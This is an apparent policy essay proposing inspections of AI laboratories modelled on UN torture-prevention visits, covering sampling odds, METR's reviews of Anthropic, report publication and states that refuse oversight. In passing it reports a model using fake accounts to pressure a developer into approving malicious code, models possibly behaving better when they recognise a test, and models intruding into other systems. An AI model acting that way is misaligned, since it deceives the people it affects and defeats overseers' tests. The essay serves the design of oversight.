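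Detention inspectors prepare by reading earlier reports, complaints and court judgments, and by talking to lawyers, families and former detainees. Many also bring a checklist. Lachsz's *Culturally appropriate, human rights compliant police custody monitoring expectations* describes a new one for Australian police custody, written mainly with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander detainees in mind. One part covers what inspectors can check during a visit, such as cells, searches and healthcare. Another covers root causes, including police culture and how well the authorities investigate abuse. An AI checklist would need both parts, because a missing log entry and the deadline that led an engineer to skip it need different remedies.

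Inspectors choose sites partly by risk. Lachsz cites a study for the Association for the Prevention of Torture which found that the risk of torture is highest in police custody. In 2024 the Subcommittee visited more police stations than any other kind of place. In a laboratory, the riskiest period may be the first days of internal deployment, when staff are using a model before testing is finished.

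The Subcommittee tells a government when it is coming, but it can withhold which police stations it will visit. A national team can arrive without notice. Unannounced visits let inspectors see an ordinary day, though the person who understands the records may be away.

On arrival, the team meets the person in charge, explains its mandate and asks about recent incidents. It then tours the whole site, including storerooms and isolation cells, and reads the registers of admissions, injuries and use of force. Private interviews usually take the most time, and the inspectors begin each one by explaining what they can and cannot keep confidential.

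The inspectors then compare what people told them with the written records. If a detainee reports nine days in isolation and the register shows three, the doctor's notes or the kitchen's meal list may show which is right. One account is rarely enough, and the accounts of two people who share a cell may not be independent.

Before leaving, the inspectors give the person in charge their preliminary findings, starting with anything urgent, but do not reveal who told them what. They also watch for reprisals against the people they interviewed. One member of the Subcommittee serves as its rapporteur for reprisals, and a national team can return a few weeks later to see whether anyone has lost privileges or been moved to a worse cell.

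### Five days at an imagined laboratory

The following example describes a visit to an imaginary laboratory that employs 1,200 people, 400 of whom can use unreleased models. Its register lists 200 internal deployments, such as an agent that writes code or a tool that grades test results.

The national inspectorate sends six people: a team leader who used to investigate air accidents, two engineers who have trained large models, a computer security specialist, an employment lawyer and an interviewer from the prison inspectorate. None of them has worked for this laboratory or owns shares in any other. They spend two weeks reading its safety framework, its incident reports, the notes of the last visit and messages that staff have sent through a secure channel. They decide to examine one rule thoroughly: nobody may use a new model until its safety tests are complete.

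The team arrives without notice at nine on Monday. The team leader spends half an hour with the most senior executive in the building. Meanwhile, the team's engineers ask for the deployment register, access logs, monitoring logs, safety test results and staff list. They want copies on a locked machine in the building within an hour, before anybody has time to alter the records. After touring the offices, the team rolls dice in front of the managers to pick 30 deployments and 20 of the 400 people who can use unreleased models. Using dice makes it harder for the laboratory to guess whether an employee's message prompted a particular request.

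The engineers start reviewing the 30 deployments on Tuesday. For each one they note when the tests finished, when staff first used the model, who approved it and whether monitoring was on. At 40 minutes per deployment, this takes 20 hours, or ten for each engineer.

The other four inspectors work in pairs and hold 30 interviews from Tuesday to Thursday, with each pair doing five a day. They see the 20 people picked by dice and ten more chosen for their jobs, including the head of security, the person who runs the safety tests, a contractor, a night-shift operator and two people who have recently left. The inspectors ask people to describe the last time they started using a new model, because most people would answer "yes" if asked "Do you follow the rule?"

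On Thursday the engineers run a small set of their own tests on the newest model. That evening the security specialist visits a rented data centre unannounced and asks the operator on duty to show how to stop a deployment and say how long it would take.

By Friday morning the team can set the written rules beside the logs and the staff's accounts.

| Written rule | Records | Staff accounts | Conclusion |
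|---|---|---|---|
| No use before safety tests are complete | Tests finished on 3 March; first use on 27 February | Two engineers say "research previews" do not count | Staff follow an unwritten exception, which the laboratory should define or end |
| Monitoring covers every agent | One deployment has no monitoring logs for 19 days | Two teams each thought the other had switched monitoring on | Nobody is responsible for checking |
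| Only 25 people can copy the weights | The access list has 31 names | Six people changed jobs and kept their access | The laboratory should review the list every month |
| Any employee can ask to stop a deployment | No requests in a year | Junior staff do not know whom to ask | The rule exists only on paper |

Any of these findings could arise without anyone having lied, and real laboratories have similar lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored.

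At the closing meeting, the team leader presents the four findings, asks the managers to correct any factual errors and reminds them that the law forbids retaliation. A month later, the employment lawyer calls all 30 interviewees, including those who said nothing critical, so that a call does not identify anyone as an informant. The lawyer calls again after six months to ask whether anyone has lost a project, a promotion or promised shares.

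The team has not opened the files of 170 deployments, spoken to most of the staff, looked at the training data or visited the laboratory's data centre abroad. It also cannot say how capable the newest model is, which would be difficult even with much more time. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

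It is harder still to establish whether the model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that a model may score well on a company's alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Inspectors should list such gaps in their report, because readers may otherwise assume that a visit that found no problems means there are none.

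### How much a sample can find

Suppose that four of the laboratory's 200 deployments broke its rules. A random sample of 30 leaves 170 unexamined, and the inspectors miss all four violations only if every one of them is among those 170. The chance of that is

170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × 167/197 ≈ 0.52,

so the inspectors find at least one violation about 48% of the time. To raise this to 95%, they would have to examine 105 deployments, more than half the total. Random sampling is good at showing that a practice is common and poor at finding something rare.

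Inspectors can improve their odds of finding a violation by using what they know to choose files. Suppose they suspect 40 deployments in which agents have unusually wide access, and three of the four violations are among them. By taking 20 files from this group and ten from the other 160, they would find at least one violation 89% of the time. If they were wrong and all four violations were in the ordinary group, the figure would drop to 23%. It is therefore sensible to choose some files by risk and others at random.

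The calculation also assumes a complete register. If two of the four offending deployments were missing from it, the chance of finding either of the other two would be only 28%.

Anthropic met this problem while investigating its own models' intrusions into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, which found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Nobody appears to have hidden the missing set. An outsider's request for the records was enough to reveal it, which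 is a point in favour of visits even when the visitors find nothing themselves.

Inspectors may also open the right file and miss the violation in it. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, their chance of detecting at least one falls from 48% to 27%. A vague rule such as "staff should test models appropriately" makes violations harder to recognise, because nobody can be certain when someone has broken it.

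Repeated visits make inspectors more likely to find a lasting problem. If each visit has a 20% chance of finding it, four independent visits have a 59% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). In August Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen a model's use, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Inspectors visiting quarterly would have come three or four times in that period and, at 20% a visit, would have had about an even chance of finding the gap.

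Real visits, however, are not independent. The same inspectors may ask the same questions every quarter, and the laboratory's staff will learn what they look for. Suppose the team has a 40% chance per visit of finding half of all lasting problems and no chance of finding the other half. The average is still 20% per visit, but four visits would find a problem only 44% of the time, and even a hundred would find it no more than 50% of the time. Changing some of the team and the method each time would help more than adding visits. The international inspectorate's repeat checks would help for the same reason.

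### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nearest real case is the work that the non-profit evaluator METR did on Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. METR published its review of that argument on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the document, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

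Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

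Reading the original documents was valuable because the public version would have given METR too favourable a view of the monitoring. But Anthropic had chosen the examples in both versions, and without logs or interviews the reviewers could not tell whether those examples were typical or whether staff followed the procedures in the report. A prison inspector who read the governor's full annual report but never entered the prison would be in a similar position.

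Even a document review can catch errors. When METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was also too small to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

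METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. An international inspectorate would also want to compare laboratories in this way, although METR needed each company's consent.

METR's access to Anthropic has since become much closer to that of a resident inspector. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company computers, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team in October, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

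Better access led METR to disagree more sharply with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating research. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers, however, cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, so publishing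 it might not have settled the matter.

OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they may not publish anything they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it weakens interviews as a source, because interviewers hope to learn what people know but never wrote down. Under OPCAT, inspectors decide for themselves how much weight to give a private account.

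Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. METR, for example, will set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, much like a prison inspector who may look anywhere in a single wing but not in the rest of the prison.

### Signs of a staged visit

A laboratory expecting inspectors can brief its engineers, much as a prison can repaint a wing and transfer a detainee who might talk. The usual sign of a briefing is that people in different teams give the same answer in the same words, though this may be innocent, since companies train their staff on policy. Inspectors can learn more by asking about details a briefing would not cover, such as who was on duty the last time an alarm went off and what that person did next. People who remember a real event tend to disagree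 about small things. If nobody can recall a time when a particular rule applied, they may know the rule only from the briefing.

Lachsz's account of the Australian checklist mentions the "blue wall of silence", the reluctance of police officers to report one another. Engineers who own shares in their company and like their colleagues may be just as reluctant. Contractors, night staff and former employees are useful interviewees because they have less reason to protect the team, although someone who left angry may exaggerate.

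Inspectors can detect incomplete logs more easily if they have a second record from another part of the company. The finance department's computing bills, for example, should roughly match the deployment register. If the bills show three weeks of heavy use and the register has no entries for that period, the laboratory has to explain the difference. Inspectors should also ask when each log was last edited, and look closely at entries from the hours after they arrived.

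A staged test is harder to spot, because it can happen without anyone at the laboratory arranging it. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. If two expert organisations cannot agree on this, a visiting team is unlikely to settle it in a week. In its risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

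Inspectors could rely less on tests and more on records of what models did during real work, when models have less reason to suspect they are being examined. They could also remove obvious clues that a test is a test, for example by copying real tasks from the laboratory's logs, and compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use. If a model breaks rules in real work but never in tests, inspectors have good reason to distrust the tests.

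Even if the model could not tell that it was being tested, a small set of tests would usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, 500 tests have about a 5% chance of showing it, and inspectors would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. The laboratory's own monitoring covers far more tasks than that, so inspectors would often learn more by planting a few known violations in the logs and checking whether the monitoring detects them.

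## Getting recommendations carried out

The team that spent five days at the imaginary laboratory made four findings but had no power to make anyone act on them. Detention inspectors are in the same position. What happens after a visit depends largely on how soon the government gets the report, who else can read it and whether anybody comes back to check.

### After a Subcommittee visit

Article 16 of OPCAT requires the Subcommittee to send its recommendations in confidence to the government and, where relevant, to the NPM. Article 12(d) obliges the government to examine them and discuss how to carry them out. The treaty sets no deadline, but the Subcommittee asks for a written reply within six months describing what the government has done and plans to do. The discussion continues after that, and in 2024 the Subcommittee held follow-up dialogues with Argentina, Australia, Bulgaria and Ecuador.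 Article 13(4) also lets it propose a short return visit, but it makes four to eight visits a year in total, so it can't make many of these.

Article 22 imposes a similar duty to examine and discuss the NPM's recommendations. NPMs do not have to keep their reports secret, and some publish one after every inspection.

The international process can be very slow. The Subcommittee visited Greece in October 2024 and adopted its report in November 2025, according to Scoop. If Greece takes the full six months to reply, its answer will arrive at least 19 months after the visit. The Subcommittee was faster with Honduras, which it visited in April 2024, and sent its report before the end of the year.

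In 2024 the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture sent seven reports and received four replies, from Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Türkiye. At least three replies answered reports from earlier years, so four out of seven is not a reply rate. None of the four governments asked the Subcommittee to publish its reply, so outsiders cannot hold them to any promises they made.

The public learns something from the press release that the Subcommittee issues after each visit. After its 2024 visit to Nigeria, for example, the Subcommittee said it regretted the lack of cooperation and called for urgent measures to end torture. But a member of parliament can't learn from a press release which police station needs a doctor, or whether the government has agreed to provide one.

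### Who publishes, and why

The Subcommittee publishes a visit report only if the government asks it to. By the end of 2025 it had presented 95 reports, of which 58 (61%) were public, according to UN Geneva. The share was almost the same a year earlier, when 55 of 89 were public. But if a government releases only part of a report, article 16 allows the Subcommittee to publish the whole text. This discourages governments from quoting only the flattering passages.

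OPCAT also gives governments that publish their reports access to money from its Special Fund. NPMs can apply separately for grants for their educational programmes, whether or not the Subcommittee has visited. The incentive to publish is probably weak, since grants averaged about $29,000 in 2024. That might help a poor country that was already inclined to publish, but it would hardly persuade a government that feared what the report would reveal.

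The older European Committee (CPT) also treats its reports as confidential in principle, but a government can agree in advance to have all future reports published. In 2025, San Marino became the eighteenth country to do so. The United Kingdom and Latvia followed in early 2026, bringing the total to 20 of the Council of Europe's 46 members by February.

European governments publish far more than OPCAT's members do. The country figures in the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) add up to 519 reports sent to current Council of Europe members by the end of 2025, of which 496 (96%) were public. Advance consent to publication explains little of this, since the 18 countries that had given it by then had published 98% of their reports (165 of 169) and the others 95% (331 of 350). Publication seems to have become normal in Europe, so a government that keeps a report secret attracts attention.

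Advance consent may make more difference to speed. The CPT (2026) published its report on Ukraine, which had given consent, about ten months after the visit. Belgium had not given consent, and the CPT's *Belgium* (2026) came out more than 15 months after the visit. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but removing a decision by ministers would understandably save time. The CPT itself drafts reports fairly quickly. In March 2026 the CPT (2026) adopted reports on visits it had made three to six months earlier.

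### Accepting a recommendation and carrying it out

A government can publish a recommendation and still ignore it. England and Wales have detailed figures on how often prisons carry out recommendations, because HM Inspectorate of Prisons, a member of the UK's NPM, follows up its own. After an inspection, the prison sends an action plan stating which recommendations it accepts. When inspectors return, usually two or three years later, they judge whether the prison has carried out each earlier recommendation fully, partly or not at all.

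The figures below come from HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2019–20* (2020). The first column shows how prisons responded to new recommendations, and the second shows what they had done about recommendations from the previous inspection.

| Type of establishment or recommendation | New recommendations accepted in full | Earlier recommendations fully achieved |
|---|---|---|
| All prisons | 81% (1,082 of 1,340) | 47% (1,149 of 2,467) |
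| Main recommendations only | 81% (287 of 354) | 25% (45 of 183) |
| Open prisons | 83% (44 of 53) | 72% (78 of 108) |
| Local prisons | 78% (310 of 396) | 41% (322 of 778) |
| Children's establishments | 83% (152 of 183) | 34% (109 of 319) |

Whether an institution accepts recommendations is a poor guide to whether it carries them out. Children's establishments accepted as large a share of recommendations as open prisons did, but had achieved less than half as large a share of the earlier ones. Prisons rejected only 4% of new recommendations outright, so it is easy to agree to one.

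The 25% figure for main recommendations is the most worrying, because these recommendations address the problems inspectors consider most important. They are presumably also harder to carry out. A governor can repair a shower in a week, but may need years to recruit enough officers.

One strength of these figures is that inspectors, rather than prison governors, judge whether recommendations have been carried out. But the inspectors also wrote the recommendations, and they may be too generous or too strict in judging whether a prison has followed them. The figures also do not show how many of the changes prisons would have made without an inspection.

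The chief inspector at the time argued that prisons that follow recommendations tend to get better results. Hatfield, an open prison, had achieved 24 of 29 recommendations and received top marks in all four of the inspectorate's tests. Hewell had achieved 14 of 57, and conditions there had got worse. This is weak evidence that following recommendations improves a prison, since a capable governor would probably both take advice and run a better prison. Liverpool fits the pattern only partly. It had achieved 49 of 72, and inspectors praised its transformation but gave it only two out of four for safety.

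More recent reports describe similar failures. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2024–25* criticised Winchester for failing to respond to most of the concerns from its 2022 inspection. In December 2025 inspectors found that Swaleside had not fully addressed any of their concerns from 2023. Both were among the worst prisons in the country, but the inspectorate has found the same problem in prisons that were improving. In April, HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2026) found that too many earlier concerns remained at a prison where the governor had brought greater stability and reduced the supply of drugs.

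Managers sometimes agree to recommendations they lack the power to carry out. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), governors in England and Wales cannot spend more than £500 on a single item without permission from senior officials. Lincoln prison had waited seven years for new boilers while spending heavily on hired ones. A laboratory's head of safety could face the same problem if a recommendation required computing power that only the chief executive could release. Inspectors should therefore address each recommendation to someone with the authority and budget to carry it out.

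### Does confidentiality help?

In 1991, Costa Rica counted on governments being more willing to let in advisers than judges. Confidentiality also makes it easier for officials to be candid. A minister who acknowledges in private that a prison is dangerous can start fixing it without first having to defend it publicly.

Russia is the clearest example of the access that confidentiality can secure. The CPT made 30 visits there between 1998 and 2021 and went to places of detention across the country. Russia allowed it to publish only four of the 27 resulting reports. Russia might have cooperated less if the reports had been public. But outsiders cannot tell what most of those visits achieved, so defenders of confidentiality cannot use them to show that private advice worked.

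The Subcommittee respects governments' right to confidentiality but urges them to give it up. It argues that publication makes recommendations easier to carry out and lets other countries learn from them. Journalists and opposition politicians can ask why a government missed a deadline only if they know the deadline exists.

European experience suggests that inspectors can publish nearly all their reports and still be given access. The CPT made a record 22 visits in 2025, when 96% of its reports on current Council of Europe members were public. However, those governments were already bound by treaty to accept visits, and most were used to public criticism. More secretive governments might behave differently.

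Publicity often fails too. HM Inspectorate of Prisons publishes its inspection reports, yet prisons had not even partly achieved 45% of its earlier recommendations. Albania publishes the CPT's reports automatically, but the CPT (2026) reported in September that the country had still not addressed structural problems from earlier visits, such as late court reviews of psychiatric detention. The Prison Reform Trust, a British campaign group, said in *PRT comment* (2026) that ministers and the prison service had too often "noted and ignored" warnings from the boards that monitor prisons.

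Governments can also reply without addressing the findings. The CPT complains that some respond to findings of police violence by reciting the laws that forbid it, as though those laws meant the violence could not have happened. AI companies could do the same by quoting their safety policies to inspectors who had found that staff did not follow them.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the secrecy of sources and the secrecy of findings as the same thing. An engineer who reports a problem needs lasting protection, and so do the notes of the interview. Inspectors can state the conclusion that too many people can copy a model's weights without revealing who told them, so it does not need the same protection. Managers have a weaker claim to secrecy than engineers, but they will volunteer more if they have some time to fix a problem before the public hears of it.

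For AI laboratories, the sensible compromise is to keep findings private for a few weeks and then publish them, without giving the company a veto. States could agree to publication when they join the treaty, as 20 European governments have done for CPT reports, and national law could bind the companies. Some laboratories would be more guarded as a result, but that is a smaller drawback than leaving the public dependent on the laboratory's own account of what inspectors found.

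### Deadlines in weeks

On the Greek timetable, a laboratory could retire the inspected model before anyone replied to the report. England and Wales have a faster procedure. When HM Inspectorate of Prisons finds an especially dangerous prison, the chief inspector sends the justice secretary an Urgent Notification within seven days. The justice secretary then has 28 days to reply publicly with an action plan. The inspectorate used this procedure four times in 2025–26.

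An AI inspectorate could work at a similar speed. The following timetable is a design inference, and inspectors would need to test it.

1. **At the closing meeting:** inspectors identify any urgent risk, and the laboratory has 72 hours to say what it will do about it.
2. **Two weeks after the visit:** the laboratory receives a draft report, and has a week to correct factual errors and request redactions.
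3. **Four weeks:** inspectors send the final report to the laboratory, the government and the international inspectorate.
4. **Six weeks:** the laboratory accepts or rejects each recommendation, gives reasons, and names a responsible manager and a completion date.
5. **Eight weeks:** the inspectorate publishes the recommendations and replies.
6. **Sixteen weeks:** inspectors return to check the most important ones.

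Some repairs, such as rebuilding the security of a data centre, will take longer than 16 weeks. In the meantime, the laboratory can move its most capable model elsewhere or stop using it for sensitive work. Inspectors should ask for a temporary measure of this kind whenever the permanent one will take more than a few months.

When a laboratory replaces a model, any recommendations about the old model should also apply to the new one unless the laboratory can explain why the problem no longer arises. Otherwise a laboratory that releases a new model every few months could close most of its recommendations by waiting.

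Inspectors would have to write quickly, and would make more mistakes than the Subcommittee, which spends a year drafting. The laboratory would catch some of them during its week for corrections. Inspectors could also publish shorter reports, since a laboratory needs to know what is wrong more urgently than it needs a full account of the visit.

### A public register and what it may leave out

The inspectorate could keep a public register listing, for every recommendation, the laboratory's reply, the responsible manager's job title, the deadline and the result of any later check. Readers could then quickly see, for example, that a company had accepted 20 recommendations and missed the deadline for 12. Under OPCAT, they would have to gather this information from scattered reports, and for 37 of the 95 Subcommittee reports they could not do so at all.

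Published reports would have to leave out some details. For example, revealing that a particular account can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval would help a thief. The inspectorate could allow redactions for four purposes: to protect security, to withhold information useful for building weapons or attacking systems, to protect individuals, and to keep trade secrets that have no bearing on the risk. It would not allow a laboratory to redact findings because they are embarrassing or likely to lower its share price.

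The laboratory would propose redactions and the inspectorate would decide, with a quick appeal to a judge. The register would still list each redacted recommendation, with its general subject and whether it was overdue. METR gave readers a similar outline of what was missing from its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what to remove.

Most redactions should also expire. Once a laboratory has fixed a security hole, there is usually little reason to hide that it existed. A redaction could lapse after six months unless the laboratory showed that publication would still be dangerous. Information about weapons would need longer protection, and an informant's identity should never become public without their consent.

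### When a closed recommendation leaves the risk in place

A register can mislead readers if it records only whether a laboratory did what inspectors asked. HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2024) guarded against this at The Mount prison by listing its concern separately from its recommendation. It was concerned that many prisoners spent most of the day locked up because too few officers were available, and it recommended retaining more staff and reducing the number of staff who could not do operational work. The prison could retain more staff and still leave prisoners in their cells, and separate entries make it possible to record both facts.

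The next table does the same for the imaginary laboratory from the five-day visit, to which inspectors return after 16 weeks. All the details are invented.

| Concern | Recommendation | What the laboratory did | What inspectors found on their return | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use models before safety tests finish | Define or end the "research preview" exception | Wrote a rule allowing previews for ten days | Staff still use untested models, now with permission | Closed | No lower |
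| Nobody checks that monitoring is on | Make one person responsible | Appointed a manager, who switched it on everywhere | Monitoring caught 6 of 20 planted violations | Closed | Somewhat lower |
| 31 people can copy the weights, though the rule allows 25 | Review the access list every month | Removed six names | 40 engineers share an account that can also copy the weights | Closed | Barely lower |
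| Junior staff do not know how to stop a deployment | Tell them whom to ask | Trained all staff | 18 of 20 knew, and a drill took nine minutes | Closed | Lower |

The laboratory has carried out every recommendation, but only the fourth problem is close to solved. A register without the last column would not show that problems remain. The inspectors are partly to blame for the first problem remaining unsolved, because they let the laboratory choose between defining the exception and ending it. They should have said that nobody may use a model before testing is complete, and left the laboratory to decide how to ensure this.

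In its recent annual reports, HM Inspectorate of Prisons has moved towards leaving prison leaders to find their own solutions to inspectors' concerns. This suits AI laboratories, because their engineers will usually know more than a visitor about how to fix their systems. But it also makes progress harder to judge, because inspectors have to establish whether the problem has gone instead of checking that a specific instruction was followed.

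A single measurement will not always be enough to establish that. At one prison that HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2026) revisited, fewer prisoners were testing positive for drugs in June, but drug use was still unacceptably high. At Swaleside, 34% of tests were positive, but so many prisoners had refused testing that managers thought the true figure was closer to 50%. In a laboratory, recorded safety incidents might fall because the models had improved, or because staff had stopped reporting incidents. Inspectors should look for a second measure that the laboratory cannot improve in the same way, such as one based on planted violations.

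The laboratory could mark an action as complete, but only inspectors should be able to mark the risk as reduced. If the laboratory completed the action but the risk had not fallen, the concern would stay open and the inspectors would write a better recommendation.

### Repeat checks and referral

Short return visits are much cheaper than full inspections. In 2025–26 HM Inspectorate of Prisons inspected 40 adult prisons in full. It also published progress reviews of 17 prisons, which checked only what had happened since an earlier inspection. Return visits sometimes show improvement. At the Harmondsworth immigration removal centre, inspectors had found detainees openly smoking cannabis and some of the worst conditions they had seen. When they returned, they found fewer drugs, better living conditions and better-trained staff.

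Woodhill prison shows why one check is not enough. It had deteriorated since 2023 despite substantial support, and it received a second Urgent Notification in March 2026. An AI inspectorate should therefore reopen a few closed recommendations on every full visit, choosing some at random so that a laboratory cannot safely let its improvements lapse.

An AI inspectorate modelled on OPCAT could not compel anyone to act, but it could refer a serious unresolved risk to a regulator that can, such as the EU's AI Office.

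Referral would blur the line between advice and punishment that Costa Rica wanted to keep clear, so the law should limit when inspectors may use it. They could refer a case if a laboratory had no good reason for missing a deadline to address a serious risk, or if it rejected a recommendation and offered no other way to reduce the risk. An urgent danger to the public would justify immediate referral. A laboratory should not be referred just for admitting a problem, because that would discourage other laboratories from disclosing theirs.

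The inspectors would send the regulator the recommendation, the laboratory's reply and the result of the repeat check, but not interview notes. The regulator would have to gather its own evidence before imposing a penalty, which would take longer but would let inspectors keep their promises to the people they had interviewed. It should also have to announce within, say, 28 days whether it would act, so that it could not quietly drop a referral.

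In the EU, inspectors would have an obvious place to send a case if the risk fell within the AI Act. In the United States, the federal government's testing centre cannot order a laboratory to change anything, and California's attorney general can seek penalties only for breaches of the state's law. An American inspectorate might therefore find that nobody had the power to act on many of its most serious recommendations, unless Congress created that power along with the inspectorate.

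## Dealing with states that stay out, delay, refuse or leave

The United States has never signed OPCAT, and it might never sign an AI treaty modelled on it. A government that dislikes inspections can stay out of the treaty, join but put off its duties, turn inspectors away, or withdraw. Governments have avoided torture prevention bodies in all four ways, usually with few consequences for themselves.

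### Most of the main AI countries never joined

The table compares countries' roles in AI with their status under the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture*, according to the Dutch government's database as of July 2026.

| Country | Status under OPCAT | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Never signed; voted against the treaty in 2002 | Home of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
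| China | Never signed | Home of DeepSeek and other leading developers |
| United Kingdom | Ratified in 2003 | Headquarters of Google DeepMind |
| France | Ratified in 2008 | Home of Mistral |
| Germany | Ratified in 2008 | Smaller developers and data centres |
| Netherlands | Ratified in 2010 | Home of ASML, whose machines chipmakers need for advanced chips |
| Ireland | Signed in 2007, never ratified | European offices of several American developers |
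| Canada, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Never signed | Smaller developers, data centres or chip industries |

Most frontier models come from the United States and China, which are not parties to OPCAT, so the Subcommittee has no right to visit their prisons. The strongest AI laboratory in an OPCAT country is probably Google DeepMind in London, which belongs to an American company.

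The two countries might still accept AI inspectors. Both have ratified the main Convention against Torture, so they accept the ban on torture but not the visits. Both also admit inspectors to private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that admits chemical inspectors gets its rivals' plants inspected in return, but knowing what happens in a rival's prisons adds little to its security. AI is closer to chemical weapons in this respect, because a model developed in one country can do harm in another.

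Even states that join may wait a long time for inspectors. France ratified OPCAT in November 2008, but the Subcommittee scheduled its first visit there for May 2026, according to Scoop's *France* (2026). The UN's shortage of money explains only the last part of that delay.

France also qualified its commitment when it ratified OPCAT, declaring that the treaty's protection for informants covers false information only if the person did not know it was false. An AI treaty should rule out both formal reservations and declarations that narrow inspectors' rights. Otherwise, a government could use such a declaration to expose engineers to lawsuits.

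### States that join and then delay

Article 24 of OPCAT allows a new member to postpone for up to three years either its duties towards the Subcommittee or its duty to set up an NPM. The Committee against Torture can then add up to two more years. Eight states in the Dutch database have declared a postponement. Seven, including Australia and Germany, postponed setting up an NPM, and the eighth, the Philippines, postponed the Subcommittee's visits.

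Some states had a good reason to postpone. Germany explained that its federal states needed a treaty among themselves, with parliamentary approval, before they could set up their part of the NPM. But a postponement can last much longer than the torture prevention treaty allows. Bosnia and Herzegovina asked in 2011 for no more than three years, but did not notify the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture of its new NPM until 2024.

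Most of the worst delays happen without a declaration under article 24, the procedure for getting more time. At the end of 2024, the Subcommittee listed 15 states that had missed the one-year deadline for setting up an NPM. Of these, only the Philippines had ever used article 24, and it had postponed the Subcommittee's visits, not its NPM.

By April 2025 the number of overdue states had fallen to 12, according to UN Geneva's *Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2025). It lists only 11, but the twelfth is presumably the Central African Republic, which was on the earlier list. Going by when the treaty took effect for each state, the 12 were about six to 18 years late, and half were more than ten years late. Liberia's deadline passed in June 2007.

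Attention from the Subcommittee may help. It had recently visited Madagascar and Nigeria and run a training mission in Benin, and all three set up NPMs in early 2025. But it also visited Gabon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024, and both were still on the list in April 2025.

Delays like these would be too long for AI inspectors. At the pace of change that Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a ten-year delay would span five to 20 generations of models.

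A treaty could prevent this by requiring a state to pass the necessary law, appoint national inspectors and give them a budget before its ratification is accepted. Fewer governments would join in the first years, but every member would have inspectors ready to visit laboratories. The international inspectorate could instead do the national body's job, at the state's expense, until that body was ready. This would suit a country with a single laboratory, though its government might then delay creating its own body.

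### Four suspended visits

By early 2023 the Subcommittee had made more than 80 visits, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia's credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit*, and it had suspended four of them. The table shows what happened in each case. The details for Azerbaijan and Ukraine come from UN News' *Citing 'official obstruction,' UN body dealing with torture suspends Azerbaijan visit* and UN News' *Citing obstruction, UN torture prevention panel suspends Ukraine visit* (2016). The outcomes of the first three visits come from Lachsz, in *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit. Why?*

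| Visit | What the authorities prevented | How the visit ended |
|---|---|---|
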